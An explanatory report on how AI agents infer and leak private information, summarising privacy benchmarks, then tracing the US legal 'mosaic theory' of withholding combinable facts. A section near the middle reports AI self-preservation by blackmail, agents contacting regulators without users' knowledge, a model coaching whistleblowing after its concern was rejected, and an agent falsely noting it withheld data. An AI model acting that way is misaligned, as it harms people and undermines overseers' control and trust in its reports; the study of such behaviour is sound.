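Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average but leaked in 88.6 per cent. Their H-score, which is zero for an agent that completes nothing or always leaks, was 20.4 out of 100. If they had leaked in only 10 per cent of the tasks, they would have scored 94. GPT-5.4 did best, but leaked in 86.4 per cent.

Four of the models also ran with readable reasoning switched on. The conclusion appeared in 81.4 per cent of their 4,000 answers, and in another 11 per cent it appeared only in the reasoning. A test that scores only answers would miss those inferences. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) shows that a record of an agent's tool calls can also reveal private facts about the user, so outsiders may not need to see the answer or the reasoning.

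How alarming the 88.6 per cent is depends on what the agents leaked. In the case Qiao and colleagues describe most fully, a help-desk agent has to check whether two records belong to the same piece of support work. One record contains a code. The other defines the code as a "packet endpoint addressing signal in a network trace" and includes an instruction not to copy this definition into the agent's note. Qwen3-32B repeated the definition, which counted as a leak. Looking up a code and ignoring an instruction is a real fault, but it is very different from working out that a colleague wants to leave. In another example, the code the agent looks up reveals someone's custody and court status, which is far more sensitive.

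Qiao and colleagues put part of the secret in every tool result that the task needed, and they say their figures do not estimate how often leaks happen in real use. The scoring model saw only the sensitive conclusion and the answer. It could not consider who would read the answer, so telling Dana something about herself counted the same as telling her manager.

General instructions to reveal only what the task needs, or to follow privacy law, did little to reduce leakage. With reasoning off, the best of three such instructions cut the leakage of four models from 89.4 to 86.7 per cent. With reasoning on, the best cut it from 81.4 to 69.8 per cent. Further training Qwen3-32B on safer answers reduced its leakage from 78.4 to 64.8 per cent on a separate set of cases, with little effect on task completion.

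The first version of this research, in December 2025, reported average leakage of about 90 per cent across eight models, and about 47 per cent with its mitigation. None of the safeguards in the 2026 revision brings leakage down to 47 per cent. Ko and colleagues' instruction may have worked much better because it named the forbidden step, whereas an agent told only to be discreet must first recognise which conclusion is the secret.

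### A profile for less than three dollars

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) studies what agents can learn about people from the public web and distinguishes three levels of exposed information. Direct information, such as an email address, appears openly on a page. Inferred information follows from the context of a single source. For example, a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne. Aggregated information can be found only by combining several sources.

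Their agent started with the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts about each person in about 21 minutes, for less than $3. About 93 per cent of the facts were right, so each profile contained roughly seven false ones. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, but made no mistakes. With GPT-4.1, the agent found 101 facts, of which about 21 were false.

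Chat models without web search got almost no facts right, so memorisation does not explain these results. The choice of people matters more, because Chen and colleagues chose academics, who publish a lot about themselves, as a worst case.

A second group of 30 volunteers, with more varied jobs and ages, each checked the facts about themselves and confirmed 92 per cent of them. This is better ground truth than a researcher's judgement that a match looks convincing. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants in two cities, the agent worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of income, all of which the volunteer confirmed. But the 92 per cent covers all three levels of information, and doesn't show how often the aggregated conclusions are correct, because an award or an online account is much easier to get right than a commute.

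Chen and colleagues also surveyed 60 people about the three levels. Respondents rated aggregated information as a more serious invasion of privacy than information inferred from a single source, but they disagreed widely about whether investigating someone's public information invades their privacy at all.

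## What do agents disclose from the messages they read?

An office agent is of little use unless it can read information that its user would not share with everyone, so most privacy tests check what the agent passes on and to whom. The secret in these tests is usually stated in a message, so the agent does not have to infer it.

### One fact and several recipients

Suppose Farah emails Dana to say she has hospital treatment every Tuesday in March, so that Dana can keep her off the rota. Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, describes this flow by five things: whom the information is about (Farah), who sends it (also Farah), who receives it (Dana), its type (health), and the terms on which it passes, known as the transmission principle (Dana needs it to plan the rota).

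A customer then asks why Farah can't come on Tuesday, and Dana's agent drafts the reply. The agent can say that Farah is unavailable, but it should not mention the hospital, because a customer doesn't need to know about a technician's health. Farah's manager may need the dates but not the reason. But if Farah collapses at work, Dana should tell the paramedics about the treatment at once. The fact is the same in every case, so a list of secret facts would not be enough to guide the agent.

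The theory gives a tester a way to describe each flow, but somebody still has to decide which flows a particular firm would accept.

### Five directions in an office

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 office tasks written with the help of a language model. In each, an employee asks an agent to send something to another person. The agent's searches can return four items the recipient needs and four related items the recipient should not see. Another model simulates the mail, chat and calendar tools, generating their contents as the agent searches.

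The tasks cover five directions of communication, with 25 tasks in each. The table averages the results of nine models.

| Direction | Recipient | Tasks in which the agent disclosed something improper |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | A superior | 40% |
| Lateral | A colleague at the same level | 36% |
| Diagonal | Someone in another part of the organisation | 30% |
| External | An outsider | 23% |
| Downward | A subordinate | 21% |

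The models were more careful with outsiders and subordinates, which suggests they could roughly distinguish people by rank and by whether they belonged to the company. They were worse at judging whether a particular person should receive a particular fact. One kind of mistake was revealing the price at which the company would walk away from a negotiation.

Across all five directions, the share of tasks with at least one improper disclosure ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because it passed on only 53 per cent of the items that recipients needed. GPT-4o showed better discretion, passing on 87 per cent of the needed items and making improper disclosures in 21 per cent of tasks. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may perform differently.

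The labels marking the right answers are also open to dispute. Three office workers with privacy training judged 200 of the items without seeing the labels. They agreed with the labels 82.5 to 95 per cent of the time, but any two of them disagreed on roughly one item in six. A model's score in the high nineties may just reflect agreement with the test designers' judgement. The automatic judge missed a disclosure in 38 of its 43 disagreements with the majority of the human reviewers, so the true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher.

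### Why a thorough assistant leaks more

Fu and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 and found that the larger versions passed on more of the information recipients needed, but also more that recipients should not have seen. A small model may overlook a sensitive line in a long meeting transcript that a large one finds. Large models are also more likely to put the user's request ahead of an unwritten social rule. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer helped only slightly.

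The wording of the request also affected what agents disclosed. In one example, a manager asks the agent to send a programmer called Ethan a summary of the problems in his recent code. Another version asks for a "thorough, concrete summary" with all relevant context. A manager could write such a request without meaning to reveal anything, but requests like it made GPT-5 disclose improper items substantially more often and pass on slightly less of what the recipients needed.

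A third version nearly doubled the share of tasks with an improper disclosure, but it is weaker evidence of bad judgement because an agent that discloses the information is obeying a bad instruction. In Ethan's case, the manager tells the agent to mention a possible delay to his promotion and a complaint to personnel.

Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut the share of tasks with an improper disclosure from 27.8 to 21.3 per cent, but the model also passed on fewer of the needed items, 81 per cent instead of 93. Telling it to consider the roles of the sender and recipient reduced improper disclosures by a similar amount, to 22.1 per cent of tasks, and the model still passed on 85 per cent of the needed items.

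### Twelve ordinary tasks

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea ran a more realistic test in 2026, with working mail, calendar, database and coding tools. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports how three unnamed models handled 12 tasks, such as welcoming new staff, processing a refund and booking a flight. There was no attacker, though one simulated customer was pushy. The institutes looked for five kinds of failure: not recognising sensitive data, sending information to the wrong audience, breaking a stated policy, handling more data than the task requires, and opening records outside the task.

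In one task, Harper Solis asks her agent to arrange a meeting with another company, Volono Labs, and to send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting include a private reminder to decide whether to sue Volono for breach of contract. The agent must send the summary to all five people who attended, but the reminder only to the three who work for Harper's company.

Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times with each model. Of the 703 completed runs, 189 (27 per cent) met every requirement for both correctness and safety. The best model did so in 40 per cent of its runs, and the other two in 18 and 22 per cent. This standard is strict, because a run failed if it missed any one of its task's 5 to 15 requirements. In every group of runs, the models met at least 80 per cent of the individual safety requirements that applied.

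Task performance and safety often diverged. When the pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded details of the supplier, two of the models handled the order perfectly in all 20 of Singapore's runs, but none of those runs was fully safe. The third model made a few mistakes with the order but met every safety requirement.

In a refund case, an agent reasoned that it must not reveal the internal warnings on a customer's record. It then told the customer that her risk level was "critical" and her status "flagged", and afterwards noted that it had not revealed the warnings. Anyone who read only the agent's reasoning would have missed the disclosure and passed the run.

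The two institutes also got different results from the same models. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model met every requirement in 58 per cent of Singapore's runs but 35 per cent of Korea's. The set-up can therefore matter as much as a change of model, and either figure may not apply to a particular firm's office.

### Using too much and reading too much

Under the data minimisation principle in European data protection law, an organisation should handle only the personal data its purpose requires. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests web agents against a version of this principle. Its 246 tasks use working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, where programmers share code. In one task, an agent had to approve a piece of code based on a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The agent approved the code and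 mentioned the absence in its comment.

Three GPT-4 models leaked irrelevant private details in 25 to 46 per cent of tasks, while two Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked them in 10 to 12 per cent. An instruction with worked examples cut GPT-4o's leaks from 36 to 9 per cent of tasks but also lowered its task completion from 46 to 42 per cent. Most of the leaks and most of the improvement came from tasks that involved writing forum posts, where an agent can freely add details.

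Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether it would be acceptable to share each secret, and concluded that the answers make models look more careful than they are. But the behaviour figures in that comparison are identical to the task-completion scores in their main results, apparently by mistake. If the privacy scores are used instead, GPT-4o gets 92 per cent when asked and 64 per cent in action. GPT-4 Turbo does about equally well at both, and the two Llama models do better in action than when asked. A model's answers about privacy are a poor guide to its behaviour, and can make it look either more or less careful than it is.

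AgentDAM supplies the private chat along with the task, so it can't show whether an agent would have gone looking for it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured over-collection in *PrivacyPeek*. For each of 1,182 invented cases, they decided in advance the least information that would complete the task. For example, a task might require two of a patient's blood test results. The agent can request only those two fields or the whole record, which includes the patient's home address and national identity number. Requesting the whole record counts as over-collection even if the agent reports only the two results.

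| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with over-collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% |

Across all ten models tested, those that completed more tasks also tended to over-collect more. But GPT-5.1 completed almost exactly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with well under half the over-collection, so completing that many tasks does not require over-collecting as much as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

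Scoring only the answers would have missed most of this over-collection. In about a third of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4 read sensitive information it did not need but left it out of its answer. An instruction to protect personal data reduced over-collection, but GPT-5.1 still over-collected in 12 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36 per cent.

### Searches that give the company away

An agent can also disclose information without writing to anyone. Suppose Dana's agent searches the web for the notice period on a commercial lease, the rules on making eleven people redundant, and the price of used workbenches. Each search is unremarkable on its own, but the search company could guess from all three that a workshop is closing.

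*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests this risk with 1,001 chains of questions, 3,403 questions in all, in which the answer to one question forms part of a later one. In 790 of the chains, some answers are in a company's private files and others are on the web. For example, the agent might read in a private file that a shop's online traffic grew by 15 per cent, and then have to find the year in which some other figure, on a public page, was also 15 per cent. This can lead the agent to put private details into a web search.

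An observer, played by another model, sees the agent's web searches in order and nothing else. Gurung and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leak:

- Intent leakage means that the observer can tell what the agent is trying to find out.
- Answer leakage means that the observer, when shown a question about the private files, can answer it.
- Full-information leakage means that the observer can state a true private fact without seeing any question.

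Under the main measure, a chain leaks if the observer gets any private answer or fact even partly right. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, leaked in 34.0 per cent of chains. A warning in its instructions lowered this to 25.5 per cent, mainly because the model searched the web less.

Gurung and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that earned a reward more likely. They rewarded it for searching in the right place and picking the right document, and subtracted a penalty for searches that leaked. A second model, trained for the purpose, estimates the probability P that a set of searches reveals something private. The penalty for a new batch of searches is the larger of two amounts:

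direct = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)

mosaic = max(0, P(recent searches with the new batch) − max(P(recent searches without it), 0.5))

Suppose the new batch alone gives a probability of 0.2 and the earlier searches alone give 0.4, but together they give 0.9. The direct amount is zero and the mosaic amount is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the new batch receives a penalty of 0.4.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains fully solved | Chains with a leak |
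|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for the task alone | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Trained for both, with all names removed from searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training for the task alone made the leaks worse, because the model searched the web more. With the privacy penalty, it still searched more often than before training, but it learned to look for the same pages in less revealing words and named the company in 17 per cent of its searches instead of 43 per cent.

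The low figure may understate the leaks. One model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, wrote the private questions, supplied the examples of leaks for training and acted as the main observer and judge, so Qwen may partly have learned to avoid only the leaks StepFun detects. When Claude Opus 4.7 acted as observer and judge on 100 of the chains, it found leaks in 14 per cent after training, down from 52 per cent before. Training clearly reduced leaks, but a stronger observer still recovers more than the low figure suggests. The chains were also designed to provoke leaks, and the observer sees every search, so these figures do not estimate how often an ordinary office agent leaks private information.

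### Harmless answers from several agents

A company may have separate agents for personnel, finance and sales, each with its own data. Someone who questions all of them can combine answers that each agent had good reason to give. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes three agents that separately hold customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Together, their answers show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. These purchases suggest that he is worried about his heart.

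The test used 119 scenarios that included both harmful and harmless conclusions. The questioner, Qwen3-32B, was given a correct plan of what to ask, so the results show what a well-prepared snoop could achieve. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful conclusions that the agents prevented, followed by the percentage of harmless ones that they allowed.

| What the answering agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
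|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned about their own data | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Also used a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| Shared their records and voted | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

Without a defence, the questioner reached harmful conclusions exactly as often as harmless ones with Qwen and Gemini. The defence in the third row, which Patil and colleagues call theory of mind, stopped most of the harmful conclusions but also blocked more of the legitimate work. Under the collaborative defence in the last row, a single vote against answering is enough for a refusal. This defence allowed more harmless conclusions than theory of mind did and, for Qwen and Gemini, no fewer than having no defence.

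GPT-5 did about as well with only the list and the record of past questions as it did with the more elaborate methods, which suggests that stronger models may be able to use a simple rule if they are given one.

Every defence that worked relied on a list of sensitive combinations of information, which is difficult to supply. In Dana's firm, nobody had listed the clues that together point to the repairs department. Patil and colleagues' collaborative defence also pools the agents' past answers, which brings together fragments that the company had kept apart.

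### Acting on what the mail contains

Some agents go beyond disclosing information to the wrong person and act against the people they work for. In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the email that another AI agent with different goals was about to replace it, or that the company was changing its strategy. Some models then acted against the company, and in one scenario they blackmailed an executive over an affair they had also discovered in the email.

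The emails contained both the planned replacement and the affair, but the model itself inferred that threatening to expose the affair might stop the replacement. Better control over disclosure would not have prevented that inference, though an agent without access to the executive's private correspondence would have had nothing to threaten him with.

A later paper, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, describes tests with staged misconduct in which some agents contacted outsiders, such as regulators, without the user's instruction or knowledge. How often they did so varied widely between model families.

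The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in July on another Anthropic simulation, in which the company was planning to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a simulated Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour".

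Here it matters a great deal whether the agent read something or inferred it. A test result can be in the record, but a cover-up is a claim about people's motives, which messages seldom settle. Suppose Dana's agent finds a safety certificate signed on a day when the engineer's calendar shows him on holiday. He may have forged it, or he may have come in for an hour without updating his calendar. Dana can find out in five minutes if the agent asks her, whereas the engineer could lose his job if the agent writes to the regulator and has guessed wrong.

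### The agent that says nothing

Now suppose Dana asks for a list of unanswered messages and calendar clashes. The agent has good reason to open the calendars with the eleven meetings and the finance director's question about the lease. It concludes from them that the repairs department will close, but writes a good list that doesn't mention the closure.

The agent would pass nearly all of these tests. In CI-Work, the judge looks for particular sensitive items in the agent's final message, so the agent could tell somebody its conclusion and still pass if that conclusion was not among the listed items. The judge in the Singapore and Korea evaluation could see the agent's reasoning, but the safety requirements concern what the agent does with data, such as what it puts in an email. In MosaicLeaks, the observer would notice only if the agent's web searches revealed its suspicion.

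PrivacyPeek comes closest to testing whether agents disclose what they infer. In some of its cases, the agent can infer something sensitive that the task doesn't require, such as a customer's pregnancy from purchases of prenatal vitamins and maternity clothes when the task needs only the customer's loyalty points. After each task, Zhang and colleagues switch off the agent's tools and ask it a question about the secret. In these cases, the models revealed the inferred information 53 per cent of the time on average, a higher rate than for any other type of case.

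But this counts as over-collection only if the agent opened records it did not need, and Dana's agent needed all of them. The follow-up question is also imperfect. If a tester asks whether a department is about to close, the model may work out the answer only then, so a correct reply does not show that it had reached the conclusion while making the list. Reading the model's written reasoning, as Qiao and colleagues did, reveals some conclusions that the model leaves out of its answer, but a model may not write down everything it infers.

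Perhaps Dana should want only that the agent keep quiet about what it infers, as a discreet human assistant would. But an agent that keeps quiet now may still reveal its conclusion later, when a colleague asks the right question, or act on it without telling anyone. On most of these tests, that agent would still score better than one that infers nothing but once copies a line it should have left out from the minutes into an email.

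## When may a government withhold harmless facts because they could be combined?

The directors of Dana's firm could rely less on an agent's discretion if they withheld some of the clues, even though each is harmless by itself. American officials have used mosaic theory for more than fifty years to argue that national security entitles them to withhold government records that are individually harmless.

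As Jaffer points out in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), it is uncontroversial that insignificant facts can become significant in combination. The dispute begins when officials use this as a reason to withhold a particular fact. Their argument needs three premises: an adversary has other relevant information or can get it, the fact would reveal a secret when combined with that information, and officials can judge this better than courts can.

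In Dana's firm, a rival who already knew about the eleven meetings could use the question about the lease to narrow the possibilities to repairs. A rival who also knew about the paused job advertisement would learn nothing more from the question, because the meetings and the advertisement already rule out everything but repairs. So the damage from revealing the lease question depends on what the rival already knows. If the landlord will tell anyone who asks, keeping the question secret achieves nothing.

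Many of the disputes arise under the Freedom of Information Act, a 1966 law that lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 7 covers some law enforcement records.

### A former CIA officer's writing

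Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and signed an agreement not to reveal classified information. After resigning, he published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency, sent magazines an article about his experiences and planned a book. The government sued in 1972 to make him submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it. Marchetti argued that the First Amendment prohibited such censorship.

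In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), Chief Judge Haynsworth upheld the secrecy agreement, but only for classified information that was not already public. The CIA had to respond to a submission within thirty days, and Marchetti could ask a court to review a refusal. That review would not cover whether the CIA had been right to classify a fact. Haynsworth's practical reason was that "what may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone who knows the context, and that judges could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to tell which facts mattered.

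Later courts relied on this passage, although Haynsworth had not examined any particular combination of facts. Judge Craven agreed with the result but not with a flat rule against reviewing classification. He was willing to presume officials were right and to demand clear and convincing evidence from challengers.

Marchetti did submit a book. The government first demanded 339 deletions, then cut that by about half, to 168, after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. Officials may have asked for too much at first as a bargaining tactic, or they may have given up passages they still thought dangerous.

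### Twenty-seven opponents of the Vietnam War

*Halkin v. Helms* (1978) concerned the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials over the interception of their international messages. In a programme called MINARET, the National Security Agency (NSA) had searched foreign communications for names on watchlists, which over time included about 1,200 Americans. In another, called SHAMROCK, telegraph companies had given the NSA the telegrams entering and leaving the country.

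In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the plaintiffs wanted the NSA to say whether it had intercepted their messages. They argued that a yes or no would not reveal how the agency worked. Judge Robb called this argument naive. He explained that the people who had exchanged the messages would know which circuits had carried them, so a foreign government that had written to several of the plaintiffs could compare the answers and infer which circuits the agency monitored.

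Suppose an embassy had written to three plaintiffs by undersea cable and to three others by radio. If the NSA admitted intercepting messages to the first three but denied intercepting messages to the others, the embassy would have good reason to stop using the cable. Robb compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic, in which thousands of innocuous pieces together show how an unseen whole operates. He held that courts owed officials "utmost deference" and needed to find only a reasonable danger that an answer would expose a secret.

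The plaintiffs also argued that if someone's name was on a watchlist, a court could presume that the NSA had intercepted that person's messages. Robb rejected this argument partly because the NSA's computers also selected messages between other people that mentioned a name. The plaintiffs therefore had no way to prove that the NSA had intercepted any of their messages.

The trial judge had heard secret testimony from the NSA and accepted the claim for MINARET but not for SHAMROCK, which congressional committees had already described at length. Robb's court read the secret affidavits and accepted the claim for both. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, also read them and was unconvinced. He pointed out that the government had admitted in another lawsuit to intercepting six of a man's messages. He also objected that the ruling gave people suing over their constitutional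 rights less access than a merely curious person had under the Freedom of Information Act.

Robb's reasoning about circuits is sound, and he names the steps an adversary would take. But three sets of judges saw the government's secret case and disagreed about what it proved. Their disagreement may support the premise that judges are poor at assessing such dangers, but it is also a reason to doubt that the danger was obvious to anyone who had all the information.

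### The universities in MKULTRA

Between 1953 and 1966, the CIA paid for research into controlling human behavior under the code name MKULTRA. Some researchers gave people LSD and other drugs without their knowledge, and at least two people died. In 1977 the lawyer John Sims and the doctor Sidney Wolfe requested the grant proposals, the contracts and the names of the institutions and researchers involved. The CIA released the proposals and contracts, along with the names of 59 institutions that agreed to be identified. It withheld the names of 21 other institutions and all 185 researchers.

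In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom the National Security Act of 1947 required the CIA's director to protect. It held that he could also withhold the names of the 21 institutions, because someone familiar with the research could often deduce who had done it from where it took place. For instance, a reader who had a university's name and a grant proposal describing an experiment could look up who had worked on that subject there.

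This is the clearest mosaic claim in the three cases because it identifies the withheld piece, the secret and how someone could deduce the secret from the piece. The evidence for it was thinner. As an example of support in the record, the Court cited a CIA officer's affidavit saying that disclosure could damage the agency's arrangements with the institutions or expose past relationships, which is a different harm from someone deducing a researcher's name. On the deduction itself, the Court mostly deferred to the director, who, unlike judges, knew "the whole picture".

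According to the Department of Justice, the CIA had already declassified the information, so it relied on Exemption 3 and the 1947 Act. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but criticised this approach. Under Exemption 1, a court must check that officials have classified information properly. The CIA could avoid that check because "intelligence source" had such a broad meaning. After *Sims*, an agency could withhold an unclassified fact because someone might infer another fact from it.

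### Classification by compilation

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out a narrower version of the idea. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

Suppose a naval base has unclassified lists of tugboat bookings, food deliveries and staff leave. A planner copies them into one spreadsheet, which shows that a particular submarine will sail on 9 March. An official could classify the spreadsheet because it connects the submarine with a date, which none of the lists does alone. Length would not be a reason to classify a spreadsheet, even one with 5,000 unclassified telephone numbers.

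The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The order forbids classifying something if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, though this rule creates no right that a court can enforce. Officials also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

Section 1.7(e) applies to the compilation and leaves the individual tugboat bookings unclassified. In *Sims*, the CIA went further and withheld single facts that other people might compile. A firm that copied section 1.7(e) would restrict the page where an agent's index puts the paused advertisement beside the eleven meetings, but it would not have to hide the advertisement itself.

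### Detainees' names and closed hearings

The US government has made mosaic claims more often since the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to Just Security, an online forum on national security law. In the months after the attacks, it detained more than a thousand people, many of them for immigration offences. Civil liberties groups used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, and when, where and why the government had held them.

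A trial judge ordered the release of most of the names. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), a federal appeals court reversed that order by two votes to one. The majority relied on the part of Exemption 7 that covers law enforcement records whose release could interfere with an investigation. Officials had argued that a full list would give terrorist groups a composite picture of the inquiry. They said a group could see which of its members the government had caught and which it had missed, and work out where investigators were concentrating. The majority found this argument reasonable and thought judges were poorly placed to second-guess it.

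Judge Tatel, dissenting, accepted that releasing some of the names might be dangerous. But the government had asked to withhold all of them, including those of people it had found to have no connection with terrorism, and had not explained how releasing those names would help terrorists. Detainees could also tell their families and the press that they were in custody. Tatel thought the majority had filled gaps in the government's case with its own assumptions.

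His objection about the innocent detainees is strong but not conclusive. If the government had published only their names, a terrorist group could have learned something from which names were missing. An official could have made that argument to the court and explained how much a group would learn. A judge who is given only a general reference to a composite picture cannot tell how many names would be dangerous to release.

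Two other appeals courts had already disagreed about closing deportation hearings. In September 2001 the chief immigration judge ordered his colleagues to close every hearing that the government considered of special interest to its terrorism investigation. Newspapers sued, claiming a First Amendment right to attend. The government answered that even small details, such as how someone had entered the country, could help terrorists who pieced them together.

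In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the court ruled for the newspapers. It took seriously the danger that harmless facts could be combined, but held that immigration judges could decide case by case whether to close a hearing. It also objected that the government's argument could justify closing almost anything connected with national security. Besides, the people facing deportation and their lawyers heard everything and could repeat it.

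About six weeks later, in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, another court upheld the blanket closure by two votes to one. It found no constitutional right to attend deportation hearings and gave weight to the government's security concerns, though it admitted they were partly speculative. The dissenting judge would have decided case by case whether to close a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, so it never settled the disagreement.

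### Pozen's criticism

The first detailed study of the mosaic theory was David E. Pozen's 2005 note in the *Yale Law Journal*, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but argued that agencies and courts had applied it in ways that made claims unfalsifiable, conflicted with the Act and invited abuse and excessive secrecy. He wanted judges to scrutinise mosaic claims more closely, although precedent was against this.

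The claim that harmless facts could be combined to reveal a secret is unfalsifiable unless the government names the secret and gives some account of the other pieces. Otherwise, nothing that could happen would count against it. If an agency releases a list of names and no harm follows, an official can say that the adversary has not yet found the missing piece, or has found it and kept quiet. If a requester shows that a fact looks harmless, the official can answer that each piece of a mosaic always looks harmless on its own.

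The Act requires an agency to justify withholding a record and requires courts to decide the matter afresh. Accepting an unexplained mosaic claim conflicts with the Act because the requester then has to prove that no combination involving the fact is dangerous, which nobody can do without knowing everything the adversary knows.

Since any fact might matter in some combination, the theory sets no limit on what officials can withhold. They also have a reason to be overcautious, because they may be blamed for a damaging release but seldom for keeping too much secret. An official can use the same argument to hide an embarrassing record, and a judge who defers may not be able to tell that the claim is made in bad faith.

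Excessive secrecy also keeps people from combining facts in useful ways. When the CIA's director learned more about MKULTRA in 1977, he notified the institutions involved, partly to help identify people who had unknowingly been subjects of the experiments. Although a university's name could lead a foreign spy to a researcher, it could also help victims learn what had happened to them.

Courts sometimes reject these claims. In *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 WNYC Studios radio report, Pozen discussed a court that had ordered the release of information about Section 213 warrants, which let investigators search a place and tell the owner later. Other critics have gone further than Pozen. In *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, Pallitto (2013) warns that the government uses the theory both to limit what the public can learn and to expand what it can learn itself.

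### When explaining gives the secret away

The best reply to Pozen is that an agency sometimes cannot explain a mosaic claim without revealing what the combined facts would show. The Supreme Court recognized in *Sims* that the explanation for withholding something can itself be valuable to a foreign intelligence agency. For example, if the CIA said that a university's name was dangerous because only one chemist there had studied a certain drug, that explanation would identify the chemist.

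If an agency refuses to answer only when it has something to hide, people will learn to treat a refusal as a sign that it does. Agencies therefore sometimes decline to confirm or deny that a record exists. The FBI's internal notes on how it has searched for records can also give clues, and in 2017 Judge Randolph Moss ruled that the FBI could withhold such notes case by case, where a savvy requester could use them to piece together protected information (reported in FOIA Advisor, 2017).

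Defenders of withholding can add that an agency cannot take back information it has released, and that its only knowledge of what an adversary holds may come from a source it must protect. A lack of public proof for an agency's claim is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false.

This is a good reason to let officials explain themselves in private, but they should still have to explain. Judges can read records and affidavits that the requester never sees, and these inspections find mistakes. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* describes a court that privately examined FBI records and found that the agency had blacked out unclassified information about a public seminar. A judge may still lack an intelligence officer's experience, but she can ask which secret the fact would reveal and what else an adversary would need to work it out.

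### Rulings and guidance of 2025 and 2026

Recent decisions suggest that courts still defer heavily to agencies. In *Turse v. DOD* (February 2025), a judge let the Defense Department withhold its investigation report on a drone strike in Somalia, finding that its written declaration adequately described the harm, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions*. In *Novak v. CIA* (February 2026), a woman sought records about her mother, whose work for the CIA the agency had officially acknowledged. Two of the records were more than 50 years old, but the judge found the CIA's account of their continuing sensitivity plausible and declined to inspect them privately (Mulvey, 2026, *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026*).

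In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A federal appeals court in Chicago held in a 2025 order that this change did not affect how it reviews freedom of information cases, according to Casemine, though some requesters had hoped for closer scrutiny. The order, which touched on the mosaic doctrine, is not a binding precedent. Government lawyers also continue to use the National Security Act, the statute from *Sims*. *Govt. Motion for Summary Judgment Memo. of Law* (2026) cites it among the grounds for withholding an entire legal memorandum.

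The FBI has been trying to keep even the names of its databases secret. Eddington (2026), in *Its Spying on Cato Exposed, the FBI Wants Its Database Names Kept Secret*, objects that the relevant exemption exists to protect unique and perishable investigative techniques. A database's name might help someone work out what the FBI collects, but the public could also use it to learn which systems to ask about.

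No ruling or official guidance from these two years appears to cite AI as a reason to withhold more information. The closest is a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees classification across the federal government. The notice forbids staff to enter classified or other controlled information into AI systems that do not meet the required security standards. It treats Executive Order 13526 as still in force but does not mention compilations.

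The notice permits an employee to give an AI agent hundreds of unclassified files, and the agent's summary could reveal a classifiable relationship. Officials could classify the summary under section 1.7(e), but by then it would already be on an unclassified system.

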